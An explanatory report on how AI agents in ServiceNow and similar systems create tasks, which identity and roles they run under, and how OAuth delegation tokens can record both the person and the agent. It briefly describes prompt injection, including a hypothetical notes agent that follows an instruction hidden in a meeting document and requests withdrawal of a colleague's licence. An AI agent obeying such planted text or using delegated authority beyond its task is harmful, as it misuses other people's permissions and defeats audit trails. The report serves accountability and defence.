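# Tying tasks created by AI agents in ServiceNow and similar systems to an accountable person

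## How tasks come to be created without a person

ServiceNow is an American software company. Large organisations use its cloud platform to manage internal work, such as laptop repairs, monitor requests, planned server changes and personnel questions. The platform stores each piece of work as a task record, a database entry with a number, a description, a state and the names of some of the people involved. For years, these records came either from people filling in forms or from fixed rules written by programmers. AI agents now create them too. An AI agent is software that uses a language model (the AI system behind chatbots) to choose and carry out steps with tools. TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce* dates the company's first product for coordinating such agents to early 2025.

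An AI agent can open a task when nobody is at work. The organisation still needs to know who wanted the task done and who must correct it if it is wrong.

### What a task record does

ServiceNow's *Working with the Task table* describes the Task table as a common base that more specific tables extend. Incidents (things that have broken), problems (each the cause of several incidents) and change requests each have their own table, which inherits the Task table's standard fields. New records always go into one of these child tables, not the Task table itself.

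Once a task record exists, the platform can set other people and programs to work on it within seconds. Assignment rules can give it to a person or group, and approval rules can send it to someone for consent. A service level agreement can time how long it stays open, and an inactivity monitor notifies people if nobody updates it. Automated processes may run scripts on it or generate further tasks.

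### The fields that can name a person

Several fields on a task can hold a name, and each belongs to a different question.

| Field | Question | Where the name usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Created by | Which account put this record in the database? | The platform writes it |
| Opened by | Who submitted it? | The logged-in user, by default |
| Requested for (catalogue requests) | Who is to receive the thing? | The submitter's choice, or the logged-in user |
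| Caller (incidents) | Who reported the trouble? | The person who contacted the service desk |
| Assigned to | Who is to do the work? | An assignment rule or a manager |
| Approver (in the approval records) | Who consented? | Approval rules, or a choice by hand |

"Created by" is the most reliable of these fields and also the narrowest. ServiceNow's *Global default fields* lists it among the system fields that the platform adds to every table and that administrators cannot delete or modify. The field holds a username as plain text. If a program made the record, the field shows the username the program ran under, not who wanted the record made.

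People often assume that "Opened by" means the same as "Created by". tuitendung (2024) asked why the two fields showed different people on some tickets in *Value of opened_by is not matching created_by*, a post on the company's user forum. The first reply said the fields were the same and differed only in display, but the example on screen contradicted this. It emerged later in the thread that the platform fills in "Created by" itself when the ticket is created, while "Opened by" only defaults to the logged-in user, and a form or script can replace that value.

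A catalogue request has no built-in field for the person who asked for it. In *Requested By field ask in RITM form*, dhruvsinghp raised this on a client's behalf, and another forum member confirmed it, explaining that if user A submits a request for user B, A appears under "Opened by" and B under "Requested for". These two fields are enough when the person who submits the request is also the person who asked for it. If a manager tells A to order a laptop for B, the request doesn't show the manager unless someone adds a custom field. Change requests do have a "Requested by" field, which defaults to the person who opened the request, but users can change it.

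The remaining names identify people who act on the task next. "Assigned to" names the person who is to complete the task. By default, the field offers only users with the IT support role, according to ServiceNow's *Important Task table fields*. An approver accepts or rejects requests based on company policy, financial or legal rules and the requester's comments, according to ServiceNow's *Working with approval requests as an approver*. A rejection stops the request.

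The designers of these fields assumed that a person would be using the system. ServiceNow defines a task's "Opened" time as the moment when "a human opened the task record for the first time". Its *Requested for* field defaults to the logged-in user unless someone has configured another value. It is unclear how to apply either definition when a program creates the record overnight. No field in the table above is meant to identify the person who wrote a rule or set a schedule months earlier.

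### Records without a form

The oldest way to create tasks automatically is the business rule, which ServiceNow defines as a script on the server that starts when a person or program views, adds, changes or deletes a record, or searches a table. A company might write one that creates a task to collect an employee's laptop when the employee is marked as departed. ServiceNow now calls business rules a "classic" form of automation and encourages customers to use flows instead, which administrators build in Workflow Studio.

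Every flow has exactly one trigger, a stored rule that starts it. ServiceNow groups these triggers into three types: changes to records, schedules, and application events such as an inbound email. ServiceNow's *Create a saved scheduled trigger* gives every fourth Friday of the month and every 47 hours and 30 minutes as examples of schedules. An end date is optional, so a flow can keep opening a task each month long after its author has changed jobs.

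Other companies' products can also create records in ServiceNow through an integration account, which is a user account for a program. ServiceNow lets such an account connect only through an application programming interface (API), the channel programs use to exchange data, and nobody can log in with it. Tenable, whose security software looks for weaknesses in computer systems, has its customers set up a dedicated account of this type. According to Tenable's *Create a User*, the account can create and update incidents if it has one of two support roles. The username on those incidents identifies the product. ServiceNow's *Explore Machine Identity Console* describes non-human identities in general as not "directly associated with a human".

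AI agents add two more routes, which differ in whether a person is present when the agent starts. The simpler route is chat. For example, an employee types that a laptop will not connect to the office network, and the agent looks up the device, tries a fix and perhaps opens an incident. The employee is the requester, the person who asked for the work, and the conversation shows what they wanted.

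ServiceNow's developer reference *AiAgent* describes the parts of an AI agent. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language, which ServiceNow marks as the most important field, and attaches tools. One type of tool reads, creates, updates or deletes records in a table. The sample agent in the reference searches the web for news and saves each article as a new record, and its tools run in a mode called "autopilot". One setting limits who may start the agent, and another determines whose identity it runs under.

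The other route is a trigger, which starts the agent with no conversation at all. Triggers are optional, and ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an AI agent* recommends one only where an event should start the agent automatically. The developer reference lists these types:

- record created, record updated, or either of the two
- email
- scheduled, at intervals
- daily, weekly or monthly, at a set time

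The email trigger covers only replies, not new messages. Whoever sets up a record-based trigger chooses a table and at least one condition, for instance that a topic is active and has high priority. The trigger also includes an objective, a line of text such as "Generate daily news summary report", which replaces the message an employee would have typed in a chat. Someone writes the objective once, and the agent receives it at every run.

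### What changes when a model decides

Automatic tasks are decades older than language models, and a flow that opens a task every Friday also does so without anyone requesting it that day. Tasks created by AI agents differ in how they come about. With a business rule or a simple flow, a person wrote both the condition and the consequence, so an auditor can see why a task exists by reading the rule and the record that triggered it.

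With an agent, only the trigger is a fixed rule. After it fires, the model reads the records, applies its instructions and determines whether a task is needed and what it should contain. For example, "open a withdrawal task for any licence unused for 90 days" sets a test that anyone can repeat, while "find licences that people no longer need" requires a judgement about each licence that nobody made in advance. With the second instruction, knowing the trigger and the instructions is not enough to explain why one licence led to a task and another did not.

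A model can also go wrong in ways that a fixed condition cannot. It can produce false but plausible statements, and a ServiceNow spokesperson told TechTarget that such errors are "mathematically inevitable in large language models". Text inside a record can also affect the outcome, whereas a business rule that compares two dates is unaffected by what someone has typed in the description. In November 2025, according to TechTarget, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni reported that wrongly configured ServiceNow agents were open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. ServiceNow responded with new guidance on configuration.

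The company answers that its agents run inside a system that has handled approvals and compliance for two decades. Customers can set thresholds at which an agent must hand a case to a human, and a manager can step in at any time. Will McKeon-White, an analyst at Forrester, wanted to see how well these controls prevent "improvisation" when the input is bad, and how well organisations can work out the thresholds for themselves. Even if the controls work perfectly, they do not identify the person who wanted a given task done, because they only limit what an agent does and when it stops.

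Agents differ from fixed rules in degree. An agent with tight instructions and a single tool may behave much like a flow, and a flow with a carelessly written condition can create hundreds of tasks that nobody wanted. But a growing number of people can set up these automations, and the author may now be anyone in the company. In October 2026 ServiceNow announced tools that let employees build assistants and automate routine tasks without writing code (Gillin, 2026, *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools*).

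### Use in 2026

Nearly all adoption figures come from ServiceNow itself. In May 2026 the company said that 23 million people use its employee portal each month and generate more than 40 million cases a year. It also claimed that its "AI specialists", packaged agents for jobs such as first-line IT support, resolve 91% of cases without reassignment. Fortune, which discloses that ServiceNow is a partner, repeated these numbers in *ServiceNow just unveiled an AI workforce that can run your entire company* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

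By July, ServiceNow was claiming that agent deployments had grown ninefold in nine months and that its AI products had passed $1 billion in annual contract value (Kahn, *Wall Street is finally starting to buy ServiceNow CEO Bill McDermott’s story*, 2026). On its third-quarter earnings call at the end of October, it claimed more than 100 customers for its AI specialists and said that use of agents in live systems had grown more than 13-fold from a year earlier (金融界, *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, machine-translated transcript). Management also raised its 2026 target for AI contracts to $1.7 billion, a figure that 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026) gives too.

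The figures point clearly enough to growth, but the amounts are hard to determine because the company gave multiples without the starting numbers. A hundred customers is also a modest count for a company that has 680 customers paying more than $5 million a year each, although customers can build their own agents without buying a packaged specialist. Contract value depends on prices and the timing of renewals as well as on use. The main limitation is that these figures cover money, consumption and cases resolved, and don't include how many tasks agents opened or how many of those were opened with no person present.

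### The licence agent

In an invented but ordinary case, Priya manages software assets at a mid-sized company, and part of her job is to stop the company paying for programs that nobody uses. Tomas, a developer, has built an agent for this. He wrote its instructions and gave it one tool that reads licence records and another that creates tasks. Priya, who has the administrator role that ServiceNow requires for adding triggers, added a daily trigger that fires if a licence is idle.

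Each night at 02:00 the trigger starts the agent. It reviews ten idle licences, ServiceNow's default limit on records per scheduled run, and opens a task to withdraw each one. One of the licences belongs to Lena, who has not asked for any change and will lose the program if a technician completes the task. Priya has never seen the list, and Tomas has not looked at the agent since he finished it. In the morning a technician finds the task in the queue, correctly numbered and described, with a username under "Created by" that depends on how Tomas configured the agent.

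Suppose Lena needs her licence on Thursday and wants to know what happened to it. She would have to find out whether the agent or the account it ran under counts as having acted. She would also have to find out who asked for the task, since Priya set a schedule but never mentioned Lena's licence, and who allowed it, since Priya switched on the trigger, Tomas supplied the tools and perhaps nobody approved the task itself. Finally, she would need to know who is accountable if the licence should have stayed where it was.

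## Whose identity an agent runs under in ServiceNow

The username that the technician finds under "Created by" should come from the agent's acting identity, the account it runs under. ServiceNow calls this setting "Run as". The account also determines which records the agent can read and change, because permissions come from roles. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator gives to an account, and an account can have many roles.

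Roles also control who may start an agent, but through a different setting. A company that confuses the two settings may restrict who can start an agent and believe it has restricted what the agent can do.

### Permission to start

An access control list (ACL) is a rule about which users may access something on the platform. Builders set one for each agent in AI Agent Studio, ServiceNow's tool for making agents. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* lists three options. By default, the ACL admits users who have at least one of the specified roles. The builder can instead admit all logged-in users, or the public, including guests who haven't logged in.

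Agents often work inside an agentic workflow, which coordinates one or more agents towards a goal. Workflows have ACLs too, and so do some of the tools that agents use. A run fails if the person who starts it, or any account it switches to, doesn't satisfy every ACL further down, including the ACLs of tools that the run would never use.

On older instances (an instance is one customer's copy of the platform), an agent without its own ACL was open by default. Since the release named Australia, newly activated instances refuse access to an agent unless a builder has set an ACL for it. Upgraded instances keep the old default until an administrator opts in to the new one, so a long-standing customer may still have open agents. According to ServiceNow's highlights for the next release, Brazil, it extends the stricter default to new types of AI component.

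None of this limits what the agent can do once it is running. ServiceNow calls the belief that ACLs define an agent's actions "a common source of confusion". Tomas could let only asset managers start the licence agent and still give it an acting identity that can edit personnel files.

### Dynamic user and AI user

A builder chooses between two settings for the identity an agent runs under. The default, called dynamic user, runs the agent under the identity of whoever or whatever invoked it, so its roles change from run to run. The other setting, AI user, always runs the agent under its own account with fixed roles. An administrator creates that account in the same table as human employees' accounts and sets its identity type to AI user.

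Chen, a ServiceNow employee, dates this choice to the 2025 releases Zurich Patch 1 and Yokohama Patch 6. The AI user option exists because some agents need permissions that the people who start them lack. Such a run would fail under dynamic user but succeeds under an AI user with the necessary permissions.

Dynamic user has the opposite problem when the person who starts the agent has too many permissions. An administrator who asks an agent to summarise a ticket would lend it every role an administrator has. ServiceNow's answer is role masking, which Chen dates to December 2025. The builder writes a list of approved roles, and the agent gets only the roles that are both on the list and held by the invoking user:

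roles in effect = invoking user's roles ∩ approved roles

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". Masking can remove roles but never add them, so a role on the approved list has no effect if the user doesn't hold it.

An agent set to dynamic user must have such a list, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*. An administrator with elevated access can switch the requirement off by ticking a box to allow all roles, which ServiceNow advises against. Masking doesn't apply to AI users. ServiceNow reasons that the administrator chooses an AI user's roles in advance and can limit them to what the agent needs.

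The Brazil release keeps these rules, according to the September 2026 edition of ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*. (Some of the company's other documentation now calls masking "role filtering".) In November, ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* described a newer way of storing the approved list, with a separate record for each role. Business units that share an agent can then add the roles they need without changing each other's entries, but they all still share one list. If the personnel department adds a role for reading employee files, the agent has that role whenever anyone who holds it starts a run, even if the run concerns laptops.

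Developers who define agents in code make the same choice with a setting named runAsUser. If they set it to an account's ID, the agent always runs as that account. If they omit the setting, the agent runs as a dynamic user and they must supply approved roles.

### From workflow to agent to tool

Suppose that Tomas places the licence agent inside a workflow and that Priya starts the workflow from a chat. She holds four roles, here given plain names: AI administrator, contract manager, licence reader and task creator. Tomas has set both the workflow and the agent to dynamic user, and both ACLs admit licence readers. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* gives the order of the checks, which would run as follows:

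1. The platform checks the workflow's ACL against Priya's four roles, and she passes as a licence reader.
2. It applies the workflow's approved list, which has all her roles except AI administrator. Three remain.
3. It checks the agent's ACL against those three roles, and the run continues.
4. It applies the agent's approved list, which has only licence reader and task creator. Contract manager drops out.
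5. If the tool has an ACL, the platform checks it against the two remaining roles.
6. If the tool is a skill (a packaged prompt for a language model) with its own approved list, the platform narrows the roles once more. Tomas's tool for creating tasks isn't a skill, so it runs with both roles and creates the task.

From the third step on, the platform uses the roles passed down by the component above rather than Priya's full set. This can cause failures that are hard to understand from the agent's settings alone. If someone leaves task creator off the workflow's list, the role is lost at the second step. The agent can then read the licences but cannot open the task, even though Priya holds the role and the agent's own list approves it.

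Running an agent as an AI user stops the narrowing of roles. If Tomas sets the agent to run as an AI user with the licence reader and task creator roles, the platform still checks the agent's ACL against the roles the workflow passed down, but then replaces those roles with the AI user's. The agent can therefore create the task even though the task creator role was missing from the roles passed down.

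If the workflow itself runs as an AI user, the switch happens earlier. The platform checks Priya against only the workflow's ACL, then checks the AI user against the agent's ACL. If the AI user has a role that the agent's ACL accepts, a person who can run a loosely protected workflow can use the agent through it, even if the agent's own ACL is strict.

Skills and other tools always run as dynamic users, whatever the builder chose for the agent. A dynamic user takes the identity of whatever invoked the component, which for a tool is the agent. A tool that belongs to an AI-user agent therefore runs with the AI user's roles, not those of the person in the chat. In ServiceNow's example, such an agent calls a skill that has a list of approved roles, and the skill gets only the roles on that list that the AI user also has.

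These limits also depend on how a tool reaches the data. Developers can write tools as scripts, and ServiceNow's ordinary scripting interface for database records doesn't enforce ACLs. Chen advises developers to use GlideRecordSecure, a version that does. Without it, a script could read or change records that the agent's roles don't give it access to.

### When no person starts the run

In a chat, the session carries the logged-in user's roles. Priya's administrator role let her save the trigger, but she isn't logged in when it fires at 02:00, and the run doesn't get her roles. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that a triggered agent runs in a system session, which belongs to the platform and not to an individual user. Role masking still applies.

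Under dynamic user, the nightly run therefore gets only the roles that are both in the system session and on the approved list. ServiceNow's access-control instructions don't list the roles that a system session carries, so Tomas would have to find out by testing. A test that he starts by hand would probably mislead him, because the agent would run with his own roles and could succeed even if the nightly run fails.

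A trigger can also name a user. As of March 2026, ServiceNow's *Add a trigger to an agentic workflow* described two ways to do this. The builder could select a field on the record that set off the trigger, such as the one naming the person who reported an incident, or write a script that returns any user. ServiceNow offered the same choice for a trigger on a single agent.

A forum thread from the previous year shows why the script option was needed. Ayman (2025), in *Triggers for AI Agents*, wanted an agent to add suggestions to new incidents in one queue. The trigger had a mandatory "Run as" field, which offered people such as the requester or the person assigned to the incident. A new incident may not be assigned to anyone yet, so Ayman asked how to choose a system account instead. Ayman later found that the May 2025 release offered a script option, and another member confirmed that it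 worked after a plugin update. The script avoids the problem of a blank field but lets a builder choose any user. Vinay49, in *Trigger AI Agent*, put their own ID in the script so that an agent that sorts customer cases would run as "Myself", whoever had filed the case.

ServiceNow's instructions don't explain whether an agent gets the roles of the user named on its trigger. They cover this setting under how to log the launch and describe it as the user the agent is "identified as" in the log. Workflows defined in code have a similar setting, runAs, which ServiceNow's developer reference *AiAgenticWorkflow* describes in one place as the name of a field from which the workflow takes its user, and in another as the ID of one fixed account. In the second case, according to the reference, the workflow actually runs as that account and doesn't just carry its name.

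The September 2026 edition of *Add a trigger to an agentic workflow*, for the Brazil release, leaves out the run-as choice, as does ServiceNow's matching page for single agents. The table numbering on both pages skips a number where the choice used to be, so ServiceNow may have withdrawn the setting or only dropped the table. Customers moving to the Brazil release should check whether existing triggers still name the same user.

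The field option would be a bad choice for the licence agent. Suppose the licence record's "Assigned to" field holds the name of the person using the program. If the builder chose that field, the log would show Lena as the user behind the run that proposed taking away her own licence.

### When the licence task succeeds

This comparison of the settings ignores the workflow and assumes that any logged-in user may start the licence agent. The approved list has two roles, licence reader and task creator. If Tomas chooses the AI user setting, the AI user has the same two roles. Priya has both roles, and Lena has neither.

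| What starts the agent | Setting | Roles in effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, in a chat | Dynamic user | Licence reader, task creator | Task created |
| Lena, in a chat | Dynamic user | None | No task |
| Priya or Lena, in a chat | AI user | Licence reader, task creator | Task created |
| The 02:00 trigger | Dynamic user | Whichever of the two the system session has | Task created only if it has both |
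| The 02:00 trigger | AI user | Licence reader, task creator | Task created, if the session passes the agent's ACL |

Lena can start the agent under either setting, but she gets nothing from it under dynamic user. Under the AI user, she could ask it to withdraw Tomas's licence and it would open the task, although she has no permission to create that task herself. If Tomas had restricted the ACL to licence readers, she would have failed the first check under either setting.

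Builders of unattended agents may prefer an AI user even when the agent needs no special powers, because they then know in advance which roles the nightly run will have (fourth row).

### The names left behind

Based on ServiceNow's description of the settings, "Created by" should show Priya's username if she starts the agent from a chat under dynamic user. Under an AI user, it should show the agent's account, no matter who started the run. For the nightly run under dynamic user, the most likely value is "system", which the platform normally writes for its own background work.

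Dmytriiev, Shyshkova and Eggenschwiler of ServiceNow similarly write, in a published question-and-answer document for a telecommunications company, that the dynamic user model "preserves the delegating user's identity in the audit trail". They say the platform ties every agent action either to that person or to the AI user, without extra configuration.

A customer reported different behavior in *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it* (2026), a February forum post comparing two ways of adding a comment to an incident through chat. The activity log showed the logged-in administrator's name when the customer used the older scripted conversation, which ServiceNow was retiring, but showed "AI" when the customer used the AI agent that ServiceNow recommended as a replacement. The customer considered this a fault. A forum member who signed as RP replied that it was correct, because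 agents update records under a system AI identity and do not impersonate the user.

RP's explanation doesn't fit the documentation, in which dynamic user is the default and the agent takes on the invoking user's identity. But the customer didn't say which setting the agent had. If it ran as an AI user, the log could reasonably show "AI", and the customer's report would not conflict with what ServiceNow's staff wrote.

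A post from the previous month, *Why Are AI‑Generated Work Notes Showing Null as the User?* (2026), is harder to explain. The customer had set a workflow to dynamic user, and its notes on a record first appeared under "AI" and later under "null", which means no value. In late February a second customer reported the same thing, and neither had found the cause. In *Ai agent studio*, garimakharb found notes signed with a code that matched no user account. These three posts are about the running list of notes and updates that people see on a record, where the display can differ from what the platform stored. In *How to find AI agent updated history*, divyanshupa had a similar problem in the history of a changed field, which is closer to an audit trail. An untraceable ID appeared in place of a name and changed after every run.

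The forum posts show that the dynamic user setting doesn't guarantee a readable name on every update. There are too few posts to show how common the problem is, and some of the cases may come from faults that ServiceNow has since fixed. A company that relies on these names should create two test records under each setting, one from a chat and one from a trigger, and compare "Created by", the visible notes and the audit history.

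The execution log and the task can show different users for the same run. For a triggered run, the name in the log comes from the trigger's run-as choice, where that choice exists. If Priya set that choice with a script that returns her own ID, the log would name her, while the task could show "system" or the AI user. *Is there a dedicated log table for AI Agent runs?* (2025), written by a customer, describes one table that seemed to follow the whole workflow run and another that seemed to follow individual tool tasks.

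The company's AI usage log has also had gaps. In *Blank User Values in sys_gen_ai_usage_log Table*, a customer reported that about half of the entries had a blank user field. A patch prevented new blanks but did not fill in the old ones.

### Choosing between the settings

The main danger of an AI user is that someone like Lena can have Tomas's licence withdrawn, because the agent's permissions no longer depend on those of the person making the request. The ACL therefore has to keep out everyone who shouldn't have the agent's powers. A builder who opens the agent to all staff for convenience in effect gives them those powers, within the limits of the agent's instructions and tools. ServiceNow also lets builders require a person to approve a tool's action before it happens, which reduces the danger if the approver checks the action carefully.

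Dynamic user prevents this escalation because the agent cannot exceed the roles of the person who started it. It is weaker against prompt injection. Suppose Priya starts the agent and it reads a comment in which someone with few permissions has planted a command. If the model follows the command, it acts with Priya's roles. A short approved list limits the damage, and ServiceNow includes errors and misuse through prompts among its reasons for masking.

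Dynamic user can also make it hard to tell whether the person or the agent acted. If the name comes through as ServiceNow's staff describe, a task that the agent opened during Priya's chat could look the same as one she typed in herself. Customers of Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, have this problem with its Rovo agents. Sadasiva filed a request in Atlassian's public issue tracker for Rovo to have its own ID, because every change by a Rovo agent appears in the issue history as a change by the person who invoked it. Auditors can't separate the agent's changes from manual ones, and the request lists no workaround. A separate ID would do roughly what the "AI" label in ServiceNow's activity log does. The ServiceNow customer who complained in February was instead missing the person's name. Some identity systems issue access tokens that name both the person and the agent.

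For requests made in a chat, dynamic user with a short approved list is the better default, because a person is present and the agent should be able to do no more than that person can. That argument is much weaker for the nightly run, which has no requester whose permissions could limit the agent. A system session is also less predictable than an account whose roles Tomas can read on one screen. An AI user with two roles suits the nightly run better, provided that only asset managers can start the agent and no other agent shares the account. If several agents shared it, the username would no longer show which of them had opened a task, and the account would tend to accumulate the roles that each of them needed.

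With that configuration, "Created by" would show the licence agent's own username. Lena could tell from it that a program had opened the task and which one, but she would still not find Priya's name there.

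## Acting for a person and acting as that person

According to ServiceNow's description, neither of its two identity settings puts both Priya's name and the agent's on the licence task. Lena needs both names to know whose authority the agent was using and which agent picked her licence. Engineers who build login systems have a standard way to send both names with a request, based on a distinction between impersonation and delegation.

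### Two ways to use someone's authority

A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. An agent impersonates its principal when it acts under the principal's identity, so the record shows only that identity. Under delegation, the agent acts with authority the principal has given it, and the record shows both identities.

Impersonation can be deliberate and approved in this context, though the word usually suggests fraud. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it as an arrangement in which the receiving system cannot tell the acting party from the person within an agreed set of rights. It is still impersonation if those rights are few, last only a minute or work only once. Under delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity and openly represents someone else.

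| What happened | Names that reach the receiving system |
|---|---|
| Priya opens the task herself | Priya |
| The agent opens it by impersonating Priya | Priya |
| The agent opens it with authority delegated by Priya | Priya and the licence agent |
| The agent opens it on its own behalf | The licence agent |

The first two rows are the same, so Lena cannot tell from the name alone which of them happened.

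In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), which argues against impersonation. According to the paper, systems often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own, which creates "a black hole for accountability and forensics". Customers of Atlassian's Rovo agents have the same complaint about Jira's issue history. South wants agents to prove what authority they hold while remaining identifiable as separate from the user.

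Agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing are the hardest case in South's account. They use the pages built for people, so they bypass the controls that apply to programs, and their clicks are hard to distinguish from the user's. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let such an agent attach a signed identity to its web requests. This would show which platform was running the agent, but not what the user had allowed the agent to do.

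### What an access token holds

An access token is a digital pass that a program shows to another system with each request. A login service called an authorization server issues it. In the common JSON Web Token format, the token is a list of labelled facts, called claims, with a digital signature. The receiving system can use the signature to check that the server issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. Anyone who holds a bearer token, the simplest kind, can use it, which is one reason to make it expire quickly.

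OAuth is the family of standards for issuing and using these tokens. It lets a calendar app, for example, read someone's flight bookings without their airline password. RFC 8693 adds a way to exchange one token for another that suits the next system.

Suppose Priya doesn't wait for the nightly run. On a Tuesday morning she asks the licence agent in a chat to review idle licences and open withdrawal tasks. Suppose also that the agent runs outside the company's service platform and has to present a token to it. The exchange would go like this:

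1. Priya logs in, and the authorization server issues a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends the server two tokens, Priya's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It asks for a new token that it can use at the service platform.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Priya. Her token may contain a claim called may_act, which names a party allowed to do so.
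4. The server issues a new token with both identities in it.
5. The agent presents the new token when it reads licences and creates tasks.

With names simplified, the new token contains these claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "service-platform",
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "scope": "licence.read task.create",
  "sub": "priya",
  "act": { "sub": "licence-agent" }
}
```

The first line names the token's issuer, and the second names the system that should accept it. The third gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The scope lists what the agent may do. The subject, `sub`, is Priya, whose authority the agent is using. The actor, `act`, is the agent making the request.

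If the act line were missing, this would be an impersonation token, and the platform would treat the request as Priya's. The agent would also get an impersonation token if it sent only Priya's token in the second step, because the server would have no second identity to include. Sending both tokens makes delegation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because Jones and colleagues leave it to the server's policy whether to issue a token with two identities.

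### Adding a second agent

Tomas might later split the work, so that the licence agent decides which licences are idle and a ticket agent writes the tasks. The ticket agent would take the token it received from the licence agent and exchange it for a new one:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "service-platform",
  "exp": 1796119320,
  "scope": "task.create",
  "sub": "priya",
  "act": {
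    "sub": "ticket-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "licence-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the request now, and the inner actor acted before it. The delegation chain is the ordered list of people and agents through which authority passed. It starts with Priya and runs from the innermost actor outwards, so the order is Priya, the licence agent, then the ticket agent.

Under the standard, the receiving system must decide access using only the main claims and the current actor. The chain lists earlier actors for information only. The platform could therefore use the chain to explain a task to Lena afterwards, but it should not refuse the request because the licence agent appears there.

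The second token also has a smaller scope and expires three minutes earlier. If S₀ is everything Priya may do, S₁ is what she passes to the licence agent and S₂ is what that agent passes on, then authority should follow this rule:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂

The symbol ⊇ means "contains all of". Priya can manage contracts, but neither agent needs that permission, and the ticket agent doesn't need to read licences. An attacker who took over the ticket agent could use this token to open unwanted tasks, but not to read licence records or change a contract. If authority could grow along the way, Priya might be named as responsible for an action she had no right to take herself.

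RFC 8693 allows this narrowing but does not enforce it. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, and leave the rest to each organisation's policy. Every exchange also requires another call to the authorization server, which takes time but keeps control in one place. South describes token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, that instead let the holder of a token make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer.

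The restricted copies make it harder to withdraw authority. If Priya cancels the licence agent's access, she has no way to cancel every copy further down the chain immediately. The ordinary exchange has a milder version of this problem, because cancelling the first token doesn't automatically cancel a token already issued from it. Short lifetimes help, but an agent can do a lot in three minutes, so the foundation's paper also suggests limiting the number of operations. For a run that reviews ten licences, ten new tasks per token would be a sensible limit.

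### When a system reads only the subject

All of this depends on what the receiving system does with the token. Suppose the company lets only the licence agent open withdrawal tasks for asset managers. Priya also uses a notes agent to write up her meetings, and a loose policy on the authorization server lets it obtain a token with her as the subject and task.create in the scope. Someone hides an instruction in a meeting document, and the notes agent follows it and asks the platform to withdraw Lena's licence.

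A platform that checks only the subject, Priya, opens the task because she is allowed to create such tasks, while one that checks the combination of Priya and the notes agent rejects the request.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension to the OAuth standard, classes this failure as a confused deputy attack, in which someone gets a program to misuse authority it holds for somebody else. Under the draft, a system that accepts a token as delegated must not treat the request as if it came from the subject alone. The draft recommends checking the subject and the current actor together, but leaves each company to decide which pairs to allow.

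The task record can also omit the agent. If the platform copies only the token's subject into "Created by", the task shows only Priya's name. The agent used delegation to make the request, but to Lena the result looks like impersonation. She can see that the agent acted for Priya only if the platform saves both names from the token.

Systems can also put the person and the agent in different fields. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a pattern for the Cognito login service that puts the agent in the subject field and the person in a custom field called onBehalfOf. This reverses the RFC 8693 layout. Both names are present, but a platform built for the standard would treat the agent as the principal and find no actor. AWS calls the pattern a custom extension, so a company that adopts it has to make sure every receiving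 system is set up to read the reversed fields.

### What an outsider should be able to check

Inside one company, the platform can look up the licence agent in a local list. An outside software supplier that receives a request from the agent to cancel a subscription has no such list. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that a third party in this position should be able to verify three things:

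- it is dealing with an AI agent
- the agent is acting for a specific human user
- the agent has permission for the specific actions it wants to take

Their design uses three credentials. The user's ID token, which ordinary logins already produce, identifies Priya. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include details such as its capabilities and known limits. A delegation token, which is new, authorises this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a token's contents), so nobody can attach it to a different agent without detection. It also includes an expiry time or a way to check whether it has been withdrawn, and may include the agent's goal and the limits on what it may do.

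Priya would log in to an identity provider, register the agent there and then issue the delegation token. The supplier could check all three credentials with the provider. Priya would sign the delegation token herself, whereas in a basic RFC 8693 exchange the authorization server signs the result. Her signature is meant to show that she knowingly granted the listed powers.

Writing those limits down is harder than signing them. South and colleagues separate limits on resources, such as "may read licence records", from limits on tasks, such as "may withdraw licences that nobody needs". Ordinary software can enforce resource limits exactly, but task limits need judgement, and a language model may misread them or follow an instruction planted by an attacker instead. South and colleagues would therefore make resource limits the foundation and treat task limits in plain language as guidance. A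 model could turn a user's plain instructions into formal rules for the user to review.

The same approach could work between agents. The licence agent would send its limits to the ticket agent, which would reply with its interpretation of them in a structured form, perhaps "create tasks of type licence withdrawal, no other access". The system would log that interpretation, and Priya or the licence agent would approve it before work began.

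The proposal has drawbacks, several of which its authors acknowledge. Users may have to sign in separately to every service their agent visits. The identity provider handles these logins and could track what a person's agents do across many services. Users who get too many permission requests start to approve them without reading them. The proposal is also a design, and it leaves open how reliably a model can translate instructions into rules. Its list of three checks is still useful without the new tokens. The standard fields in RFC 8693 identify an actor but not what kind of thing it is, so the service platform could not tell from them whether "licence-agent" is a language model or a simple script.

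### Drafts and their status

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the main technical standards for the internet, approved RFC 8693 as a proposed standard. The extensions for AI agents are still Internet-Drafts, early working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

RFC 8693 doesn't explain how to get the user's consent for a particular agent. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed a flow for this in which an application names the agent when it sends the user to the authorization server. The server can then show a consent screen that lists the application, the agent and the requested permissions. It issues an access token only if the agent's own token matches the agent that the user approved. This access token names the user, the application and the agent separately.

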